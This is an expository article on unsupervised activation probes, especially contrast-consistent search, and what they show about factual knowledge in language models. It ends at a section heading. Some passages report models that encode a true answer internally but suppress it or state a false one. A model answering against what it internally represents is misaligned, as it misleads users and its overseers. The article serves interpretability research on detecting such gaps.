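# What unsupervised activation probes reveal about factual knowledge in language models

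## Activations, probes and three meanings of "the model knows a fact"

An unsupervised activation probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a language model's internal computations without labels marking statements as true or false. They build such probes because a model's answers don't reliably show what it learned in training. The model may repeat a common error or state a guess confidently. If it computes whether a sentence is true on the way to its answer, a probe might detect that directly. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the best-known unsupervised method, attempts this with pairs of opposite answers. Whether a successful probe shows that a model knows a particular fact, such as that Lyon is in France, depends a good deal on what "knows" means.

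### From a sentence to a score

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token of "The city of Lyon is in France." into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of computations called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps within each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers for "France" can depend on those for "Lyon". A small neural network then transforms each token's numbers separately. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's numbers for the last token.

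An activation is the list of numbers that a given layer computes at a given token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. Most researchers take the activation at the final token, here the full stop, because attention can draw on the whole sentence by then. They assume that the signal they are looking for is present at that token, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a signal which arises at "France" may not survive until the full stop.

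A linear probe computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, one subtracts the average activation μ of the training sentences from the activation h, multiplies each of the 4,096 results by its own weight, and adds everything up. A function σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

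p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, which are 2, −1 and 0.5 after the subtraction, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and −2. The sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, which gives a p of about 0.62. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the probe classifies the statement as true. The weights w form a list of the same length as the activation, so we can picture them as an arrow in the space of activations. If true and false statements fall on different sides along that arrow, it is a truth direction. The probe's only input is the activation, not the sentence itself, and the language model stays fixed throughout.

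The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe almost always scores false statements above true ones. Probes that Poulis and colleagues fitted to plain city sentences, in layers 4 to 10 of the Llama model, scored close to 0 on city sentences containing "not". AUROC describes a whole set of statements, so a value of 0.95 means that one in twenty true–false pairs is in the wrong order, but it does not show whether the Lyon sentence belongs to one of them.

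### Fitting with and without labels

To fit a supervised probe, someone labels a few hundred sentences about cities as true or false, and an algorithm adjusts the probe's weights until its scores match the labels. An unsupervised probe uses unlabelled contrast pairs, in which the same question or claim appears twice with opposite answers, such as "Is Lyon in France? Yes" and "Is Lyon in France? No". One answer in each pair must be wrong, so CCS looks for a direction that gives the two halves opposite and confident scores.

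The argument for unsupervised probes is that labels carry the labeller's knowledge and errors. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, say the advantage of CCS is that it does not assume the model sorts sentences as humans do. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Anyone with a map can label this false, and a supervised probe is then trained to classify the model's activation as false, even if the model's training text never mentioned Bissau and so gave it no basis for treating the sentence as false. The problem is worse for contested questions, which have no settled labels to train on. Herrmann and Levinstein mention whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, which is the sort of question where one would like to see inside the model.

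Unsupervised probing still depends on human judgement, though. Someone has to write the pairs, and so decides how the two halves differ. If a direction gives the halves of every pair confident and opposite scores, the reversed direction does too, so someone also has to decide which end counts as "true". And researchers need labels to measure a probe's accuracy, even though they don't use them to fit it.

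### Three claims about Lyon

"The model knows that Lyon is in France" can stand for any of these:

- The model stores the fact. Its weights hold information from which the missing part can be recovered, so that "The city of Lyon is in" leads to "France".
- Its activations separate true from false. "The city of Lyon is in France." and "The city of Lyon is in Canada." produce activations that differ in the same way as those of other true and false sentences.
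- It uses the separation. When someone asks where Lyon is, that difference in the activations helps to bring about the answer, and altering the difference would alter the answer.

A model can store a fact without its activations separating true statements from false ones. To predict well after the word "in", the model must retrieve "France" from its weights. At the full stop, it has to predict the beginning of the next sentence. Comparing the country in the text with the one it would have predicted may help with that, for instance if one false sentence tends to precede another, but a model could recall the country without ever making the comparison. In a one-layer toy model, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that a truth direction forms in phases during training. Philosophers make a similar distinction. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024),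 a model may answer a question about a capital correctly because its internal states contain the information, but those states need not amount to knowledge or belief.

A probe can also succeed by reading information that the model does not use. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), attributes this to how the experiments work. Researchers train the probe after the model, so the probe's success reveals a correlation that may play no part in the model's predictions. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such information epiphenomenal, meaning that it is present in the activations but has no causal effect on the output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asks models which of two events causes the other, then compares a linear probe's reading with the model's own "Yes" or "No" from the same run. The paper claims that models can encode the causal direction and still fail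 to express it in the answer.

A more demanding test is to change the activations and measure the effect on the model's answers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a general direction that sorted true from false across very different kinds of statement, with accuracies between 0.85 and 1.00. They then pushed the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along the general direction, and along directions specific to one subject area, while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each push, they measured the gap in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong one of the same type. Although the general direction had sorted statements well, pushing along it moved the answers the wrong way, shrinking the gap by 0.07 on average. Most of the subject-specific directions widened the gap, and the average over all of them was an increase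 of 0.05. These effects are small, since a change of 0.07 shifts the odds between two answers by about 7 per cent.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a starker case from a small test of one model, Minerva-7B. On 25 prompts where the model suppressed the true answer, removing the direction that a linear probe used to detect falsehood never brought the true word back, whereas removing a direction tied to the false word brought the true word back on 11. Models do sometimes use what a probe finds, however. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering the model Qwen2-7B along a learned correctness direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points over 617 questions, while steering along a random direction had no significant effect.

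Schouten and Bloem also give a geometrical reason to treat the failures as slightly weaker evidence. A probe's weights give the direction that best separates activations into two groups. This is the same as the direction in which an activation must be shifted to turn "true" into "false" only if truth is uncorrelated with everything else the activation encodes. If truth is correlated with, say, how common the words are, the two directions differ, and an experimenter who shifts activations along the weights and sees no change may have used the wrong direction.

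### Who supplies "France"?

In nearly all these experiments, the tester writes the complete statement and the model reads it. The probe classifies "Lyon is in France" as true or false but does not produce the answer "France". Aiersilan (2026) makes this explicit in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, which tested probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The benchmark supplies the candidate answers, half of them right and half wrong, and linear probes on the best layer reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000. On the same questions, methods that measured disagreement among several answers written by the model reached at most 0.541. Aiersilan does not conclude that these methods are bad, because how much the model's own answers vary has little to do with whether a benchmark answer is right.

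The difference affects what we can infer about storage. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, while identifying one country among about 200 takes between seven and eight bits. A tester could run the probe on "Lyon is in" followed by each country. If France scored higher than every other country, that would be decent evidence that the model holds the fact, although the tester would still have supplied the list. The strength of the evidence from a single correct verdict also depends on the wrong alternative. A model that has learned only that "Lyon" looks like a French word could reject Japan and perhaps Canada, but Belgium would be harder to rule out.

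### What a high score has to beat

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred sentences, even a meaningless one. Researchers therefore test probes on statements that were not used to fit them, and careful researchers also add comparison conditions.

The simplest control is a random direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which is about a different property (whether a model is being tested or is in ordinary use), drew ten random directions per layer in six models and got AUROCs near 0.5 everywhere. An average near 0.5 is expected, since reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. The narrow spread around that average is what shows that random directions did not separate the two kinds of text.

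A second comparison uses an untrained network. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitted four kinds of probe to its activations on statements about animal classes. The probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, whereas all four reached 1.0 with the trained weights. So the separation between true and false statements comes from training, at least for this model, layer and set of statements. The separation may still reflect something other than truth, because training also gives the network information about which words tend to occur together.

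Shuffling the labels before fitting a probe tests the procedure itself. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a three-class probe's accuracy was 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and 0.332, about chance, with shuffled ones. Belinkov describes a stricter variant, due to John Hewitt and Percy Liang, that uses random labels a probe can predict well only by memorising individual items. The drop in performance from the real task to this one is the probe's selectivity, which tends to be high for linear probes and low for more complicated ones. Aiersilan lists neither a shuffled-label nor an untrained-network comparison. The stricter variant would have been useful for one of Aiersilan's four benchmarks, which draws 400 items from 78 facts. The same facts therefore almost certainly appear in both the fitting and the grading data, which makes a perfect score less impressive.

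A probe can pass all of these and still track something other than truth. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that high accuracy does not rule out reliance on superficial patterns in the text, and adds a classifier that uses only the words as a further comparison. Herrmann and Levinstein think the problem goes beyond wording. Test sets have to consist of settled facts, and for facts like "Lyon is in France", "true" coincides with "easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners".

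To test items the model cannot have seen, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names and wrote sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No training text could show whether such a sentence is true, so a probe that tracks what the model has learned should class it as neither true nor false. Across 16 models, the ordinary two-way probes frequently and confidently classed such sentences as true or false, even though the researchers had added a procedure that let them abstain. A probe like that would also have labelled a statement about Lyon true or false if the model had never come across the city, and with two options it would have been right about half the time. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad concede that invented names are an imperfect stand-in for unfamiliar real ones. A made-up word may look odd to a model in ways that the name of a real but obscure town does not.

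## Contrast-consistent search on ten question sets

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search for situations where nobody can reliably label the answers. Developers train models to imitate human text or to please human raters, and both kinds of training can reward false statements. Burns and colleagues argue that truth has a structure few other features share, because a claim and its negation can't both be true. But later work proved that features unrelated to knowledge can have this structure too.

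### From two answers to one prediction

For the contrast pair about Lyon, a researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each. Call these activations h₊ and h₋. They differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and partly because one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest. To remove the first, the researcher averages the "Yes" activations over the whole question set, does the same for the "No" activations, and subtracts each average from its own group:

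x₊ = h₊ − μ₊ and x₋ = h₋ − μ₋

The averages have to come from a larger set of questions in the same format, because using the Lyon pair alone would subtract each activation from itself and leave zero. "Yes" should be the right answer to about half of the questions. Suppose that, along some direction, a true text adds 1 to the activation and a false text subtracts 1, on top of whatever the word "Yes" or "No" contributes. If the questions are balanced, these truth contributions average to zero, so subtracting the average leaves them in place. If "Yes" is right nine times out of ten, they add 0.8 to the "Yes" average, and a true "Yes" text keeps only 0.2 of its signal after the subtraction. If "Yes" is always right, it keeps none.

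Burns and colleagues balanced all their question sets. In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, Angsten and Hays (2023) showed that label imbalance can make the method fail. But real activations are less tidy than my ones and minus ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) fitted CCS to worked solutions of school maths problems. It did significantly worse when every solution in the training set was correct, as one would expect. To their surprise, it did about as well as usual or better when every solution was incorrect.

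The probe itself has the same form as a supervised linear probe, p = σ(w · x + b), where b is a constant that shifts the threshold. It gives the "Yes" text a score p₊ and the "No" text a score p₋. An algorithm then adjusts w and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is small when at least one score is close to 0; without it, a probe could score 0.5 on everything and have no loss at all. Burns and colleagues ran the fitting ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. To answer a question, they averaged the two estimates that the pair provides:

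P(Yes) = ½ [p₊ + (1 − p₋)]

Say the probe gives "Is Lyon in France? Yes" a score of 0.9 and the "No" version 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. P(Yes) is ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the prediction is "Yes".

In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) advise against reading 0.85 as the model's confidence that Lyon is in France. P(Yes) exceeds 0.5 exactly when p₊ exceeds p₋, and therefore exactly when w · (x₊ − x₋) is positive. The constant b cancels, so the prediction depends only on the difference between the two activations. A probe that scored the halves 0.9 and 0.8, as if both were true, would still predict "Yes". CCS therefore compares two answers to the same question, and it can do this well without sorting single statements into true and false.

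Fry and colleagues also give an example of misleading scores. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. On one set of yes-or-no questions, CCS gave much more confident scores when fitted to the encoder's activations than to the decoder's, but its accuracy was 52.3 per cent on the encoder and 97.8 per cent on the decoder.

### Which end of the direction is "true"

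Swapping the scores gives "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9. The consistency loss is (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is again 0.04, so the total loss is the same. But P(Yes) is now ½ (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, so the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". Reversing the arrow w produces this swap exactly if x₊ and x₋ are mirror images of each other, and roughly if they aren't. The loss therefore can't distinguish a probe that is right about every question from one that is wrong about every question.

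Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy on each test set under both readings and reported the higher figure. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, points out that this takes one bit of information from the test labels. The effect on a benchmark is small. With 400 test questions, a probe whose answers were unrelated to the correct ones would average about 52 per cent instead of 50. The missing bit matters more for a single fact such as whether Lyon is in France, because the answer is itself one bit, and someone who doesn't know which end of the direction means "true" can't get it from the probe.

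The original paper proposes a way to identify the "false" side without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Canada" on opposite sides. If the sides do correspond to truth and falsehood, one of these statements is true and the other false, so "Lyon is in France and Lyon is in Canada" must be false, and the side it falls on is the "false" side. As a check, joining the two with "or" should give a true statement, which should fall on the opposite side. This works only if the model can process such combinations and a probe fitted to simple answers also works on compound sentences. Burns and colleagues present the method as possible in principle but used the labels for their results. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (2023).

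### The accuracy figures and the questions behind them

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten question sets, with about nine wordings per set. They drew 1,000 questions from each set (500 from the smallest), fitted the probe on 60 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. They mainly compared the probe with the model's own answer to each question, which was whichever of the two options had the higher probability under the model. Models often favour one answer whatever the question, so the researchers shifted the threshold until each answer came up half the time, a method they call calibrated zero-shot.

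CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, and the model's calibrated answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time. A supervised probe, treated as a ceiling, reached 83.7 per cent, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the calibrated answers and the probe. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers and 6.9 for the uncalibrated ones.

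These averages cover five models. They exclude T0, because its developers had already trained it on nine of the ten question sets. The four-point advantage is also very uneven:

| Model | Calibrated answers | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |

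Without T5, the average advantage falls to just under two points. GPT-J is the only one of the five models that, like most current chat models, simply predicts the next token from the preceding text. On GPT-J, CCS was 16 points below the supervised probe.

How well these figures measure factual knowledge depends on the questions, most of which don't require a model to remember facts.

| What the model reads | Question sets | What it has to judge |
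|---|---|---|
| A product or film review | Amazon, IMDB | Whether the review is positive |
| A news item or an encyclopedia entry | AG News, DBpedia | What the text is about |
| A passage with a claim or a question | RTE, QNLI | Whether the passage implies the claim or contains the answer |
| A passage with a yes-or-no question | BoolQ | What the answer is, given the passage |
| A short story or an event | Story Cloze, COPA | Which ending, cause or effect is likelier |
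| A practical goal | PIQA | Which of two methods would work |

In the first seven sets, the text given to the model contains the information needed to answer. The other three require general knowledge about how people and objects behave. None of the ten tests whether the model remembers where a city is or when someone was born, so a model with no information about Lyon, for example, could do well on all of them. The paper gives "Are cats mammals?" as an example of a question that CCS could answer, but none of its question sets is made up of such questions.

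*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) provides some more direct evidence from a newer model, Gemma 3. The researchers ran CCS 100 times on the model's middle layer, using generic factual questions. In 70 of the 100 runs, the probe classified held-out questions of this kind with at least 90 per cent accuracy. CCS can therefore find a direction that works for ordinary facts, but the researchers needed labels to decide which runs to keep.

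### Does CCS find more than the model's own answer?

A probe would be most useful where the model's answer is wrong but its activations still separate right from wrong. To create such a case, Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a series of absurd questions and answers, such as one stating that the 1992 Olympics were held on the moon. They hoped the model would imitate the bad answers even if it "knew" better. With UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

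I think this result, which comes closest to showing knowledge behind a false answer, is weaker than it looks. In a footnote, the researchers report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so accuracy may have dropped because the input was odd and not because the model was copying falsehoods. They do have some evidence of copying. After the absurd prefix, the most probable next words on film reviews included many numbers, as did the answers in the prefix. But responding to a film review with a number fails to address the question, which is different from answering it falsely. The prefix barely reduced the accuracy of the other models' answers. GPT-J's rose from 56.0 to 59.2 per cent, and DeBERTa's fell from 76.3 to 75.5, less than the drop in its CCS accuracy from 78.5 to 75.4. Even in UnifiedQA, the result depended on which activations were used. CCS fitted to the decoder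 fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, about as much as the answers did.

A test on DeBERTa is more convincing, at least for sentiment. The researchers used a version trained only to fill in blanks, gave it Amazon reviews without any blanks, and put the word "positive" or "negative" near the start of the prompt. The model's predictions at the last token should therefore contain little information about the review. CCS was 93.7 per cent accurate using the activations, compared with 71.6 per cent for an answer extracted from the model's predictions.

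The probes also transferred between question sets. One fitted to Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent across the sets, slightly better than fitting a separate probe to each. It can't have been relying only on the words "positive" and "negative", because other sets use different answers. Roger found that one probe fitted to several sets together did about as well as separate probes. These results suggest that the sets share a feature, but it could be as broad as "this answer suits the text before it". Burns and colleagues also took the better of the two possible readings of a probe's direction for a given test set. If they did so in the transfer tests too, a direction that pointed the right way on one set and the wrong way on another would have counted as a success on both. *Still no lie detector for language models* found that CCS and a supervised method "fail to generalize in very basic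 ways".

According to the original paper, CCS needs a direction that separates true inputs from false ones, which requires a model that can evaluate the input and "actively" does so. The researchers add that it isn't clear when this happens. The condition matters a lot for specific facts because CCS will fail if a model stores Lyon's location but doesn't check the sentence against it.

CCS can also fail when a model's activations do separate right answers from wrong ones. Roger added a remark such as "That's right!" after the answers given to GPT-J. In the last layer, the accuracy of CCS dropped sharply while that of a supervised probe did not, so the separation was still there. Eight layers earlier, the added text reduced CCS's accuracy less. Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J's last layer mostly holds what the model needs to predict the next token. A poor CCS result is therefore weak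 evidence that a model lacks a fact, especially if it comes from only one layer.

### Random directions and principal components

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with the model's answers and with a supervised probe, but not with a random direction. Roger made this comparison with UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only the question sets on which a supervised probe reached 90 per cent accuracy. On some easy sets, random directions averaged 75 per cent. Scoring each direction by the better of its two possible readings adds only about two points on its own, so it can't explain this result. A random direction can do well if the difference between right and wrong answers is large and spread over much of the activation space.

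In a reply to the post, Burns welcomed the result as further evidence that accurate directions are easy to find, but doubted that it would hold for most models and question sets. He also disputed the claim that CCS did not beat random directions by a huge margin, because raising accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent cuts the errors to a fifth. His objection is fair for the easy sets, but the margin was smaller across the five question sets that Fry and colleagues used, where random directions scored 63.9 per cent and CCS scored 71.1. On GPT-Neo, another model that predicts the next token, random directions did slightly better than CCS (56.0 against 55.1).

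Roger then tested whether the direction that CCS finds is the only good one. He fitted 20 probes in sequence, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, ruling out the first direction lowered it from 92 to 91 per cent. But when he instead removed the direction from the average false activation to the average true one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50 per cent.

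These two results are more compatible than they seem. If activations had only two numbers, with every true statement at (1, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1), either number alone would separate them perfectly, even though the two directions are at right angles. Deleting the first number would leave the second intact, but deleting the component along the diagonal, which joins the two averages, would put every statement at (0, 0). Part of Roger's finding therefore follows from geometry and would hold for data unrelated to language models.

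If the 20 probes give the same answers to the same questions, it makes little difference which one a researcher uses, and Burns said in his reply that he would then regard them as equivalent. But probes with similar overall accuracy can disagree about particular questions, and if these do, the CCS answer about Lyon depends on which probe the fitting happened to find. Roger found that repeated runs on one question set arrived at roughly the same direction, at least where the probes were accurate. That stability doesn't show that this direction represents what the model believes better than the other 19 do, or that any of them represents it.

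He also checked whether the probes were consistent, the property that was supposed to single out truth. A probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4 has a loss of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2. CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on questions held back from fitting. They often scored both halves of a pair as true or both as false, but were still frequently right because the predicted answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Part of the accuracy therefore came from probes that lacked the consistency the method was based on.

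Principal component analysis, a simpler method that uses neither loss, does about as well as CCS. It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences x₊ − x₋ and predicted one answer for positive values along that direction and the other for negative ones. Its accuracy was 70.1 per cent, against 71.2 for CCS. In the tests by Fry and colleagues, it averaged 73.1 per cent, two points more than CCS, and did better in three of their four settings.

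The similarity isn't a coincidence. Let s₊ and s₋ be the positions of the two halves along some direction. Subtracting the group averages has made the mean of each equal to zero, so the variance of their difference is:

mean(s₊²) + mean(s₋²) − 2 · mean(s₊ · s₋)

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the total when the two halves have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have both properties that CCS looks for. Fry and colleagues conclude that the contrast pairs drive the method's success, and that the exact form of the loss isn't essential. Schouten and Bloem describe the two-part loss as only partly understood, and they also get similar performance after replacing it with an eigenvalue problem that has an exact solution.

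If the probe's success comes mostly from the contrast pairs, it will find whatever varies most between the two halves of the pairs after the averages are subtracted. Burns and colleagues think the success of principal component analysis suggests that truth is a salient feature in these models. Right and wrong answers do seem to differ strongly on their question sets, but a researcher with unlabelled questions of another kind would have to assume that the same is true of those.

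### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Burns also co-authored *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), the paper in which CCS loses most clearly to a newer unsupervised method. That method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. It starts with a few random labels, then gradually adds and revises labels to find a set in which the model can predict each one from all the others. The labels are also subject to simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

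| Task | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K (checking maths solutions) | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| Alpaca (choosing the better of two responses) | 53.0 | 68.0 |

The CCS figures are for its best layer and the better of its two readings, so if anything they favour CCS. The gap is partly due to retraining, because CCS fits a small probe and leaves the model unchanged, while ICM trains the model on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples that it has labelled itself. Wen and colleagues also can't rule out that the Llama models had seen the benchmarks in their original training data, though they give reasons to worry less about this. Even so, ICM recovered 90.9 per cent of the TruthfulQA answers from the model's outputs without being given labels, close to the 92.0 per cent from training on the correct labels, so the low CCS score can't be due to the model lacking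 the information.

CCS is still used as a baseline. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 16 methods for detecting false or unsupported model output. Canavan and colleagues, who still use labels to choose which end of the direction counts as true, also tested it on questions that have no right answer. They fitted several methods, including CCS, to Llama 3.1 70B using a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements. Ideally, correct and incorrect solutions would get extreme scores and the political claims would fall in between. With every unsupervised method, the maths solutions accounted for less than 60 per cent of the variation in scores. A figure of 50 per cent would mean that the political scores were just as spread out. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is artificial and that some methods only separated maths from politics. Still, the result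 is consistent with Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's finding that two-way probes confidently classified claims about invented towns.

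## Probes that learned a random word or a character's opinion

The argument for CCS assumes that few features other than truth give the two halves of a contrast pair opposite and confident scores. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reject this assumption in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), proving that every yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. In their experiments, probes learned which of two random words ended the text, or what a fictional character thought of a film. Researchers call this an identification problem, because the loss and the unlabelled pairs don't determine which property the probe will measure.

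### Any yes-or-no property can have zero loss

Take any property that a question either has (h = 1) or lacks (h = 0), such as containing an even number of letters. Now imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" version of each question the score h and the "No" version the score 1 − h. Substituting p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h into the consistency loss gives:

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

The confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)². Since h is either 0 or 1, the smaller of h and 1 − h is always 0, so this loss is zero as well. No probe can do better, because both terms are squares. The prediction is:

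P(Yes) = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The probe therefore answers "Yes" to exactly those questions that have the property (Theorem 1). "Is Lyon in France?" and "Is Lyon in Canada?" both contain 14 letters, so the letter-counting probe answers "Yes" to both with full confidence and zero loss. The loss compares only the two halves of one pair, so it does not connect the answer about France with the answer about Canada.

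Theorem 2 extends this to imperfect probes. For any probe and any list of desired answers, another probe has the same loss and gives those answers. Its scores match the original's wherever the original gives the desired answer, and are 1 minus the original's wherever it doesn't. If the scores for Lyon are 0.9 and 0.2, they become 0.1 and 0.8, so P(Yes) falls from 0.85 to 0.15 while the consistency loss stays at 0.01.

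The original confidence loss would change, because it only rewards scores near 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋, which is 0.01 in both cases. The theorem doesn't really depend on this correction, because exchanging the two scores of a pair also reverses the answer and leaves the original loss unchanged. If each pair can be reversed separately, the loss leaves one bit undetermined for every question, whereas reversing a whole CCS direction leaves only one bit undetermined in total.

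### Which labellings can a linear probe express?

Both theorems are about a probe's scores and place no limit on how the probe computes them, but a CCS probe can only take a weighted sum of the activation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that such a probe can express an arbitrary labelling, or that training would find it.

When there are few questions, a linear probe can usually reproduce any chosen labelling. Suppose a researcher fits the probe to 600 contrast pairs, which give 1,200 activations of 4,096 numbers each. The weights must give a fixed large positive value to every text that should score near 1 and a fixed large negative value to every text that should score near 0. Each activation therefore adds one linear equation in the 4,096 unknown weights. With 1,200 equations and 4,096 unknowns, a solution exists as long as no activation is a weighted sum of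 the others.

Subtracting the group averages makes the "Yes" activations add up to zero, so the values that the probe gives them must also add up to zero. Making some values larger than others can achieve this, unless the labelling gives every question the same answer. A linear probe can therefore express all but two of the 2⁶⁰⁰ possible labellings of 600 questions, with a loss arbitrarily close to zero.

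This only applies to the questions used to fit the probe. On new questions, a probe fitted to a labelling by number of letters would probably predict that label no better than chance, because there is little reason for the model to encode the count along a consistent direction. Testing on held-out questions therefore excludes most arbitrary labellings, but not those based on a property the activations encode, such as the topic of the text or the opinion of someone in it. Whether training finds truth or one of these other properties depends on the prompt, the model and the fitting algorithm, and Farquhar and colleagues see no theoretical reason to expect truth. If someone fits a probe to a few hundred questions and reads off the answer about Lyon from the same set, without a held-out test, even the arbitrary labellings are not excluded.

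### "Banana" and "Shed"

The experiments used three of the original ten question sets: film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and topic classification. The main model was Chinchilla, a next-token predictor with 70 billion parameters. The others were T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. In each condition the researchers fitted 50 probes from different random starting points and reported all of them, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss.

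In the first experiment, each film review appeared in a pair of texts, one calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both texts for the rest. Without these words, the unsupervised methods identified the sentiment well. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 per cent. Principal component analysis and k-means, a method that sorts points into groups by distance, separated the texts by the added word instead. The 50 CCS probes differed only in their starting weights, but their results were split, and a substantial number identified the random word perfectly.

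It isn't obvious how a probe can do this. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so the word alone can't give them opposite scores. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest an explanation in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, which is that a model may also encode combinations of features. Let a be +1 for the answer "positive" and −1 for "negative", and let r be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Suppose some direction in the activations encodes the product a · r:

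| Final word | "Positive" text | "Negative" text |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 |

The two halves of each pair have opposite values, as CCS requires. The values in each group average to zero when the words are equally common, so subtracting the group averages doesn't remove the pattern. A probe along this direction has low loss, and its answer depends only on the random word.

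Truth has the same form. If s is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, a text is true exactly when a · s is +1. The activations can contain both patterns, and an unsupervised method tends to find the one that varies more.

The researchers gave the random word a big advantage by putting it last, since they took activations at the last token. They admit that such a drastic feature is unlikely in real data. The effect was weaker in other tests. On topic classification with Chinchilla, principal component analysis and k-means still identified the right answer well, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, although some CCS probes still learned the word.

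On T5-11B, every unsupervised method was near chance at topic classification, but a supervised probe succeeded. Farquhar and colleagues infer that the information was present but perhaps not salient enough for the unsupervised methods to find. The supervised probe's success is weak evidence for this, because they tested it on its own training data, where a linear probe with enough weights can fit even meaningless labels.

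A tester checking whether a model holds a fact about Lyon wouldn't add "Banana" on purpose, but half of the questions might come from one website and half from another, with a difference in phrasing that the tester hasn't noticed. Farquhar and colleagues propose altering the prompts as a sanity check. If an irrelevant word changes the probe's answer about Lyon, the tester should discard the probe. If the answer stays the same, the probe could still be responding to words the tester didn't try.

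### Alice's opinion, stated and implied

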